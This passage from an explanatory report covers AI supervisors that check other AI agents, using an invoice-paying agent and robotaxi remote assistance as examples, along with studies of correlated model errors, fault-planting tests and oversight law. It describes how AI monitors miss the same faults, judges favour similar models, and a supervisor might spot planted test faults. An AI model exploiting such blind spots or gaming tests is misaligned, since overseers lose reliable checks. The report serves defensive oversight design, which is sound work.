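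The chain of supervisors can also end with something simple enough for people to verify, as it does in Simplex. The possibly perfect monitor serves this purpose, and a spending limit could do the same for the invoice agent.

The firm can also limit the damage by letting the AI supervisor hold payments but not change amounts or bank details. The supervisor can still hold far too many payments or too few, but the firm could often notice this by counting them. If the supervisor normally holds 1% of payments and suddenly holds none or 30%, someone should find out why.

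### A day of invoices

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 bills that the agent would pay today are bad, because they are forged, inflated or for goods that never arrived. The firm has three checks:

1. Fixed rules block duplicate bills and payments to bank accounts that are not on the firm's own supplier list.
2. An AI supervisor reads each remaining bill along with the firm's records of orders and deliveries, and holds suspicious payments. It does not see the agent's explanation, which could pass on the agent's mistake.
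3. A person reviews the held payments and releases or rejects them.

Suppose the rules catch 8 of the 20 bad bills and block no good ones. The AI supervisor misses 25% of the other 12, so it holds 9. It also wrongly holds 1% of the good bills, or about 100. The reviewer releases all the good bills that were held, but also mistakenly releases a third of the bad ones.

| Checks in use | Bad bills paid | Good bills left unpaid |
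|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 12 | 0 |
| Rules and AI supervisor | 3 | 100 |
| Rules, AI supervisor and reviewer | 6 | 0 |

The reviewer doubles the number of bad bills the firm pays, but without a reviewer, 100 suppliers a day would go unpaid. Reviewing the 109 held bills for five minutes each takes about nine hours, while checking all 10,000 bills for two minutes each would take 333 hours.

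The rate of false interventions largely determines how many reviewers the firm needs. If the AI supervisor wrongly held 5% of good bills, reviewers would have 508 bills to check, which would take 42 hours. Only one in 56 would be bad, so the reviewers would probably become less careful and release more bad bills.

The firm can reduce this problem by using a different threshold for each bill. If a hold costs $10 in staff time and delay and always prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when the bill's amount multiplied by the chance that it is bad is more than $10. The supervisor should hold an $8,000 bill if the chance that it is bad is above 1 in 800, but a $50 bill only if the chance is above 1 in 5. This works only if the supervisor's probabilities are accurate, which the firm could check by comparing them with what reviewers and suppliers later found.

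The supervisor should also track the due dates of the bills it holds, because a late payment to an electricity company could do more damage than a small fraud. If nobody has reviewed an important bill a few days before it is due, the supervisor should move it to the front of the queue and alert a named person, while continuing to hold the money.

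## Checking that the two AI systems do not fail together

In the invoice example, the AI supervisor missed a quarter of the bad bills that got past the fixed rules. The firm would have to measure that rate on bad bills the agent had already missed, because if the two systems' errors are correlated, the supervisor could miss a much larger share of those than of bad bills in general.

The firm can start by listing what the two systems share, which suggests where they might fail together. It then has to count how often they fail together.

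### What two AI systems may share

| Shared by both | How both could fail at once | What separation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned the same wrong idea of what a genuine bill looks like | Very high, because most large models learn from much of the same public text |
| Base model | A bill that confuses one probably confuses the other | The price of a second model, and the work of testing it |
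| Developer | The same training methods leave the same gaps, or one faulty update reaches both | A second contract and a second set of updates to check |
| Instructions | Both follow the same mistaken or ambiguous rule | A few days of someone's time, plus sorting out conflicts between the two versions |
| Input documents | The same false bill or outdated supplier list misleads both | Links to other records, and staff to keep those records accurate |
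| Computing provider | One outage stops both | A second provider, and some delay as data moves between the two |

An outage is usually the least dangerous of these failures, because people notice it and unapproved bills wait. Failures caused by shared training data are worse, because both systems keep running and nothing looks wrong.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes a similar list for AI systems that write, defend and test software, and argues that the usual tests of independence no longer work for them. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model. Even different models may have learned to make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models,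 which found security weaknesses in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same mistakes from every model.

Giving the two systems separate instructions is easy, but so is overlooking the instructions they share. When Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers, they traced some of the failures to an ambiguous description of an angle. A program could measure the angle directly or work from the remainder of the full turn. The two methods are equivalent in exact geometry, but they gave different answers in very close cases because of how the programs had to compare numbers. Someone has to rewrite an ambiguous instruction, because adding another model does not fix it.

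### How similar models' mistakes are

Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that they fail together, and researchers have found several ways to correct for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%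 by chance.

This kind of match is the worst outcome for a supervisor, because the payment goes through when the agent and the supervisor reach the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the disagreement can at least send the bill to a person.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to have chosen the same wrong answer if the same company had built them. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other characteristics, this difference was only about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

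Models choose some wrong answers more often than others, so random guessing is an imperfect baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer, then combined that estimate with the pair's own error rates to form a stricter baseline. On average, pairs still failed together more often than this baseline predicted.

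#### Similar models as judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy with a measure called CAPA. If A is how often two models agree and E is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated, it is

(A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, the result is 0.46, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical answers. (CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts differently from one that is 99% sure.)

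Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the accuracy of the models being judged. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. An invoice supervisor could likewise be too lenient towards an agent similar to it.

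Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers could not establish why, and their measure covered only multiple-choice questions.

#### The strongest models

Newer results suggest that the problem extends to frontier models, the most capable ones available. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. On 300 safety cases, where their average accuracy was only 71%, the correlation was 0.60.

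Some of this correlation could arise because certain cases are hard for every model. To check, Hossain and colleagues used weaker models' errors to measure difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the average correlation between frontier models on the first set of cases and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety cases.

Two strong models can still make a better pair than two weaker models whose errors are less correlated. By the earlier formula for joint misses, two of these frontier models would both be wrong in about 5% of the 400 cases. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open-weight models, whose errors were much less correlated, at 0.20. But these models were wrong a third of the time, so two of them would both be wrong in about 16% of cases.

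Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items but otherwise made errors independently. A majority vote of the simulated judges was right 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real ones.

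Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences that people dispute, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a different task with clearer answers, where the panel was right 93% of the time.

### Why real work may differ

Most of these results come from exam questions or choosing between two answers. An invoice supervisor does a different task, so its errors could overlap with the agent's more or less than in these results.

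The multiple-choice format can itself create some overlap. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, searched results from 24 models for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, which has no equivalent in paying bills. But that pattern depended on one small model, and Kohli found almost the same correlation after reversing the order of the answer labels. Letter preferences are therefore unlikely to explain most of the overlap.

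Models' errors may overlap less on tasks closer to an agent's work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined how well Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could check whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, partly because the models differed in strictness. On coding tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory.

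This is encouraging, but raw overlap can look low even when errors are correlated. Suppose overlap is the number of cases both models got wrong divided by the number that at least one got wrong. If two models each err on 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, their overlap would be about 5%. An overlap of 16% would therefore be about three times what chance predicts.

Real use also changes the mix of cases. A fraudster who finds a kind of bill that both systems accept will send more bills like it, so joint failures could become more common than in any benchmark.

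Finally, an average correlation can hide a weakness that only some models share. Hossain and colleagues showed this with ten judges by altering the answer key so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong more often. When they had altered 20% of the answers, the correlation between the judges' votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, which looks like an improvement. But the decisions with the strongest majorities were right only 79% of the time, down from 90% when 5% of the answers were altered.

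### Counting joint misses

The firm therefore needs to measure how often the agent's own check and the supervisor miss the same faults on its bills. Suppose it collects 1,000 bills with known faults and mixes them with good ones. It runs both checks on all the bills, without showing either the other's verdict. Each misses 100 of the faulty bills, a miss rate of 10%.

If the misses were independent, both systems would miss about 10 of the same faults. Suppose the firm finds that both missed 55. The correlation between their misses is then

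(0.055 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.5

When tested alone, the supervisor misses 10% of faults, so it might be expected to catch 90 of the 100 that the agent's check missed. It catches only 45. An independent supervisor that missed half of all faults would have five times the miss rate when tested alone, but it would be a slightly better backup because it would catch about 50 of the 100.

The 55% is based on only 100 bills, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 65%. If the firm had started with 100 known faults instead of 1,000, the estimate would depend on about ten bills and would mean very little.

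It is also useful to break down the misses by type of fault. The table shows one way the same totals could arise.

| Fault | Bills | Agent's check misses | Supervisor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 500 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong bank details | 300 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Service never provided | 200 | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **100** | **55** |

The supervisor is an excellent backup for wrong amounts, catching 18 of the 20 faults that the agent's check missed, but a poor one for services that nobody provided, catching 12 of 60. The firm could not have found this difference from the overall correlation of 0.5.

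#### Where the known faults come from

The result depends on which faults the firm uses. Faults that staff invent may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's real mistakes. The firm could instead use bills that fooled the agent and that a supplier or auditor later questioned, but this leaves out mistakes that nobody has caught.

Ghanem suggests using both kinds of fault. The firm would divide the supervisor's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on independently planted faults. A ratio of 1 suggests that the two systems fail independently, and a higher ratio suggests shared blind spots. If the supervisor missed 55% of the agent's mistakes and 10% of the planted faults, the ratio would be 5.5.

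A high ratio could also mean that the agent's mistakes are unusually convincing and would fool any supervisor. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a way to separate these explanations, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged the wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had produced them. The analysis controlled for how readily each judge accepted wrong answers in general and how convincing each model's wrong answers were. If a model still tended to accept its own errors after these adjustments, that would show it is a poor choice to supervise a copy of itself.

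The firm should repeat the count whenever it changes either model, because a supervisor that works well with one agent may share the blind spots of the next. It also should not assume that newer models will be easier to supervise. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

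### Reducing the overlap

#### Another model family

Switching the supervisor to another company's model is the most obvious remedy, and it probably helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's found 56.7%.

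Part of that gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors.

The firm could look for a model that differs more. Tieman and Markou compared models by compressing samples of their writing together, since texts that share patterns compress to a smaller size. Pairs with less in common tended to fail together less often, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.22). This method might help the firm choose which models to test first, but the firm would still need to count their joint misses.

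A weaker model can also be a good check on a stronger one. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. By the earlier formula, an open-weight model that is wrong 34% of the time would repeat about 45% of a frontier model's mistakes, while a second frontier model that is wrong 8% of the time would repeat about 60%.

However, the weaker model would also reject about a third of the frontier model's correct answers. If the same rates applied to invoices, the firm would have to review more than 3,000 good ones a day.

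In the 1,000-fault example, suppose a different model has the same 10% miss rate but lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4. Joint misses would fall from 55 to 46, which is worthwhile if the second model costs little more than the first.

#### Other sources of evidence

Two different models can still reach the same wrong conclusion if they read the same false bill. Zanolini (2026) concludes in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that organisations should count approvals by independent source rather than by number of votes.

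The firm would gain most from catching bills for services that nobody provided, because the bill itself may contain no sign of the fault. The supervisor could instead look for confirmation from the manager who was supposed to receive the service. If this caught 36 of the 48 bills in that row that both systems missed, total joint misses would fall from 55 to 19.

The manager has to confirm the work directly. If the agent fills in the record from the bill, the supervisor appears to have two sources but has only one. Managers also forget to confirm work, so the firm would have to remind them or delay paying some genuine bills.

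#### A fixed rule checker

Ghanem points out that, for the kinds of fault they cover, fixed rules and formal proofs do not share a trained model's blind spots. A short program could compare each bill's amount and bank details with the firm's records. If those records were correct, the program would catch all seven joint misses in the first two rows of the table, but none of the other 48.

This is still probably the first remedy to adopt, since it is cheap and causes few false interventions. Combined with the managers' confirmations, it would reduce joint misses from 55 to 12 without changing models.

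#### A human sample

People can look for the faults that remain. There is some evidence that people's mistakes overlap less than those of AI models. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But this comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most people had chosen. The estimate also assumes that the people are interchangeable.

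*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. On 568 questions, the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are older, and forecasting is very different from checking bills.

A reviewer who looks only at held payments will never see a bill that both systems approved, so the firm also needs to check a sample of paid bills. Ghanem warns that people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. The reviewers should therefore see the bill and the firm's records, write down their decision, and only then learn what the AI systems decided.

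This is difficult because bad bills are rare. In the earlier example with all three checks in use, the firm still paid 6 bad bills a day out of 10,000. If reviewers checked 200 paid bills at random each day and recognised every bad one, they would find one about every eight days.

The reviewers could catch many more bad bills by using the count of joint misses to choose which bills to read. If all six bad bills were among 1,000 bills for services, checking 200 of those each day would find about one a day. The reviewers should still read a few bills of every other kind, in case both systems share a blind spot that the 1,000 known faults did not reveal.

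## Testing a supervisor and meeting legal requirements

A daily sample of paid bills shows how an invoice supervisor handles ordinary work. But the most dangerous cases may come up only a few times a year, and a remote centre for cars might go months without one. A company therefore has to create such cases deliberately, and it can test a person and an AI system in much the same way.

### A test in seven steps

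1. List the failures that the supervisor should catch and the time available for each. For example, an agent has to stop a car with someone trapped underneath before it moves, and an invoice supervisor has to hold a forged bill before the bank sends the money.
2. Plant known faults among ordinary work, without telling the supervisor which cases they are. A remote centre can show agents simulated scenes on their usual screens, with the controls disconnected from any real car. An invoice firm can submit forged bills that name one of its own bank accounts, so that a miss costs nothing.
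3. Cut the connection in each direction, and separately freeze the video. A car on a closed track should reach its safe state, and the invoice agent should stop paying.
4. Overload the queue by sending several times the usual number of requests at once, with planted faults among them.
5. Measure what the supervisor caught, what it missed and how long it took.
6. Repair whatever caused the misses, which may be a badly worded question or a cluttered screen rather than the person who answered.
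7. Repeat the test with new faults after every software change.

An update can create new failures for the supervisor to catch. A 2025 Waymo release, for example, caused its cars to start passing stopped school buses. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that it checks in every release cycle that its cars still refuse unsafe path suggestions from agents. A company also needs to test whether agents still catch the car's mistakes.

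In their letters, the companies describe how they check staff. Tesla audits selected sessions each week and takes agents off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. Waymo measures agents' correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies those who make mistakes until they have retrained.

These checks mostly concern how agents answer requests, so they reveal little about dangers a car never reported. Handling time is also a risky target, because an agent who wants to look fast may only glance at a school bus. Instant decertification could discourage agents from admitting near misses. Aurora tries to avoid this problem by forbidding retaliation against employees who report safety concerns.

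In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. Its auditors spent several days at a remote centre and confirmed that Waymo's practices matched the AVSC's industry guidance. Such an audit can show that a company follows sound procedures, but not how often its agents overlook a danger, and none of the seven letters gives that rate.

### Five measures

| Measure | What to count | Easy mistake |
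|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Dangerous cases in which the supervisor did not act in time, as a share of all dangerous cases | Counting a correct but late command as a success |
| False interventions | Actions taken when the system was behaving correctly, as a share of all such cases | Testing only dangerous cases |
| Time to effective action | Time from the start of the failure until the system's behaviour changes | Stopping the clock when the agent presses the button |
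| Availability | Share of urgent cases in which a qualified supervisor was free and connected | Counting hours instead of cases |
| Performance under load | The first four measures at two, five and ten times the normal number of requests | Sending one request at a time |

The company should report the share of cases in which the agent met the deadline, because an average response time can hide failures. Suppose an agent has 10 seconds to stop a car, and takes 4 seconds in 90% of tests and 30 seconds in the rest. The average is 6.6 seconds, which is within the limit, but the agent would be too late one time in ten.

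Availability figures can be misleading in a similar way. A remote centre that is unreachable for five hours a year is available 99.94% of the time. But if a fifth of the year's urgent requests arrive during those five hours, as they might in a blackout, the centre is available for only 80% of urgent requests.

The company also has to measure misses and false interventions with the same settings, because an AI supervisor that blocked every payment would have a miss rate of zero but would also block every legitimate payment.

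### How many trials are enough

If a supervisor misses a share p of dangerous cases, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A supervisor with a miss rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a miss only 4.9% of the time. If a supervisor does get through 300 trials without a miss, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For other targets, the number of trials needed without a miss is roughly

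n = 3/p

To support a claim that the supervisor meets a target of 1 in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 trials if the supervisor misses no cases, about 47,500 if it misses one, and about 63,000 if it misses two.

A test that requires a perfect score will often fail good supervisors. A supervisor that misses only 0.5% of cases, half the 1% limit, has a 78% chance of missing at least one case in 300 trials. A company that can run more trials should do so and allow a few misses.

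Repairing and retesting can also produce a false pass. Suppose a supervisor has a 1% miss rate and none of the repairs lowers it. If the company keeps running new sets of 300 trials, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten sets will have no misses. The company should decide in advance how many trials it will run and report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

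The trials must also be independent. Showing 10 scenes to 30 agents produces 300 answers, but if a scene is confusing, many agents will get it wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same scene, the 300 answers provide about as much evidence as 44 independent trials. If there are no misses, they support a miss rate below about 7%, whereas 300 independent trials would support one below about 1%.

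An AI supervisor might get through 30,000 planted bills overnight. People would need 167 hours to answer 30,000 questions at 20 seconds each, or less than two and a half hours for each of 70 agents. Inventing that many different questions would be much harder than answering them. If each trial were a ten-minute simulated emergency, the total would be 5,000 hours.

Many backups do not need a miss rate as low as 1 in 10,000, because they matter only when the main system fails. In the earlier example of a fleet with 100 dangerous failures per million trips, a supervisor who missed 1% of them would leave one crash per million trips.

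After a small software change, a company could rerun every fault the supervisor has missed and add 300 new ones. This would be a sensible check for new problems, but it would not support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for the new version. The earlier trials still count only if the company has good reason to think the change would not affect their results.

### Why real failures may be harder to catch

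These calculations apply to planted faults, and a supervisor may do worse on real ones. Testers can plant only the failures they have thought of, and their forgeries may be cruder than a practised fraudster's. Human agents may be more alert when they see a planted fault every hour than when their last real emergency was months ago. An AI supervisor might recognise planted faults by a quirk of the test, such as the same odd date format on every forged bill.

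Operating records contain the real mix of cases, workloads and delays. A company can review crashes, hard braking and suppliers' complaints to check whether the supervisor had a chance to act each time, though this will miss failures that nobody noticed. It can also turn the failures it finds into new tests.

Two reviewers can help estimate how many failures are missing from the records. Suppose they separately study the same month of video. The first finds 40 dangers that the supervisor missed, and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. The second has therefore found 60% of the first reviewer's cases. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second has probably found about 60% of all the cases, so the total is about 50. Together they have found 46, so about four remain. If both tend to overlook the same kind of danger, the true number is higher.

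Records also need a denominator. Without the number of takeovers, for example, nobody can turn Tesla's five remote-driving crashes into a rate.

### The number that seven companies kept private

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. According to his office, all seven declined to say how often their staff intervene.

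Tesla did not answer the question, citing trade secrets. May Mobility argued that the numbers "could be misleading" because its rate was changing quickly and companies do not measure it in a standard way. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop suggests that its software has improved at avoiding obstacles, but it does not show whether remote interactions have become less frequent overall.

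Waymo gave the fullest explanation. It said the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of its driving system, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. It also called the data a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing.

Waymo is right that a raw count can mislead, as two imaginary companies show.

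| Per million miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests the car resolves first | 17,000 | 100 |
| Requests an agent answers | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Answers that change the car's plan | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 19 |

Company A's cars send help requests ten times as often as Company B's, but Company B's agents change the car's plan more often and give three times as many wrong answers.

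However, Waymo's objection is a reason to publish more numbers rather than withhold all of them. Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the car's plan, and answering that would have largely met the objection. Waymo also treats the request rate as informative. In the same answer, it says that better software has reduced requests per mile and that it uses request data to plan staffing. The rate matters even more for judging the remote centre, because outsiders need it to estimate how many requests a surge could bring.

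The trade-secret argument is stronger, but a regulator could still see the figures in confidence or publish them a year later.

Missy Cummings, the robotics professor who criticised Waymo's staffing after the blackout, suspects another motive. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes her as saying that disclosure would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are". Markey's office likewise argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Both may be right, but a car that needs more help is not necessarily more dangerous, because stopping to request help may be safer than continuing without it.

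### What the law requires

In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) called remote operators an "important redundancy mechanism" but said they can add new risks without proper oversight. The main laws cover who may do the job and what powers they need in much more detail than how well they must perform.

| Law | Main requirement | If the supervisor does not respond | Who is responsible for an error | Status |
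|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules | Trained remote staff who can stop the car | The company must have a plan for a lost connection | The company receives traffic notices and must be able to pay for crashes its cars cause | In force, with some parts phased in |
| Germany's Road Traffic Act | A person who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the automation | The car enters or stays in its safe state | The vehicle's keeper, and the supervisor if at fault | In force since 2021 |
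| UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed operator for journeys without a responsible person on board | Left largely to regulations | An insurer pays victims first; regulators can penalise the operator | Passed; full regime planned for the second half of 2027 |
| US federal law | No general standard for remote staff | No general rule | Mostly a matter for state law | Bills and drafts |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | No fixed response time | Fines for breaches; other laws cover compensation | Original start date August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay |

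#### California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) describes them as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for remote staff, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services.

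The most important change for redundancy is that every remote assistant must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, with its automated functions inactive. Motional had told Markey that its agents could direct a car to stop in some situations, though its software remained responsible for the manoeuvre. The ability to stop a car, which California requires, could help in a case like the Cruise crash, but the rules do not require anyone to watch each car continuously, so an agent may not know that a stop is needed.

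Remote assistants must have training and certification for each type of request they answer. They also need a valid driver's licence, though the text does not explicitly require an American one. Remote drivers face stricter rules and need a state permit, a licence held for at least three years, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years.

A company seeking a driverless permit must describe what triggers a request to remote staff, how quickly they respond, and the average and maximum latency. It must also explain how it tested whether its operations can cope with those delays. The required information about remote operations does not include a miss rate.

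Other provisions address problems like those in the San Francisco blackout, when city staff struggled to reach Waymo. Since July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), companies have had to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of an official request, direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from cars, so a company could meet it while hundreds of cars waited for an agent.

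A separate rule requires companies testing driverless cars to report monthly on vehicles that become immobilised, including how long each was stuck and whether remote assistance tried to move it. These reports should make long waits more visible. This duty began 120 days after the rules took effect, in late August. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that another rule penalises companies when their cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.

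If an agent's mistake leads a car to break a traffic law, police can send a notice to the company. The company must also prove that it can pay damages for collisions its vehicles cause. Ordinary injury law still determines who was at fault. An employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence at work, but liability is more complicated for contractors, which the rules also allow. Waymo manages its overseas agents through outside vendors.

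The rules also allowed driverless heavy trucks in the state. The Teamsters union is suing the DMV over that change, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

#### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a human who can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must enter its safe state and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves only if it is safe. The car must refuse even an approved manoeuvre if it would endanger people.

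The car therefore stays stopped if the supervisor does not respond. It must also enter its safe state if the connection fails. Under the law, most of the supervisor's duties begin when the car signals a problem, so the supervisor offers the same weak protection against errors that the car does not recognise.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties. The keeper is liable for injuries even when it is not at fault, up to €10 million per accident. The supervisor can also be personally liable for negligence, but the keeper has to insure them.

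#### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. A licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on these journeys. Regulators will be able to fine operators or suspend their licences, and operators will commit an offence if they withhold certain safety information from regulators. This could give regulators access to intervention rates, though the public might not see them.

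Under the Act, a vehicle does not travel autonomously if an individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. If a company paid someone to watch each car, ready to stop it, its cars might therefore no longer count as self-driving, even though that person would be a much better backup against unrecognised errors than one who waited for requests.

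If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, a separate Act from 2018 makes the insurer pay the victims first. The insurer can then seek the money from whoever was responsible, which could include the operator.

#### US federal proposals

No federal standards governed remote assistance when Markey's office reported in March 2026, but individual companies can still have federal obligations. Zoox, for example, told Markey that its exemption from some vehicle standards allows remote guidance but comes with training and reporting requirements.

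The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, latency, and reporting. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July to standardise how companies deal with emergency crews.

A broader proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would create a national database of crashes and miles travelled, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). The bill's January draft would also override some state restrictions, which could weaken rules like California's. Crash and mileage data alone would not show how often remote staff step in.

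#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

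Giving someone a stop button is easier than making sure they use it well. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation that argued, at talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who approves strikes "reflexively" exercises little, if any, judgement. A company could show more convincingly that it meets Article 14 by planting faults and measuring how many its overseers catch.

The article does not apply to every autonomous system. Driverless cars fall mainly under the EU's separate vehicle rules, and an agent that only pays a firm's bills is probably not high-risk. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies need to check which date applies to their system.

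#### When the supervisor is an AI system

An AI supervisor cannot fill the roles that several of these laws reserve for people. California defines remote assistants and remote drivers as natural persons, Germany defines its technical supervisor the same way, and Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. A company may add an AI supervisor as another safeguard, but it still needs a person with the required powers.

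An AI supervisor also cannot pay damages or lose a licence. If it approves a forged bill, the firm bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the fraudster, its bank, an insurer or the company that supplied the supervisor. The firm's contract with the supplier should therefore state who pays for a missed fraud or a wrongly held bill, and what happens if the supervisor stops responding. The firm should also keep its test results, since it may later have to show it had good reason to rely on the supervisor.
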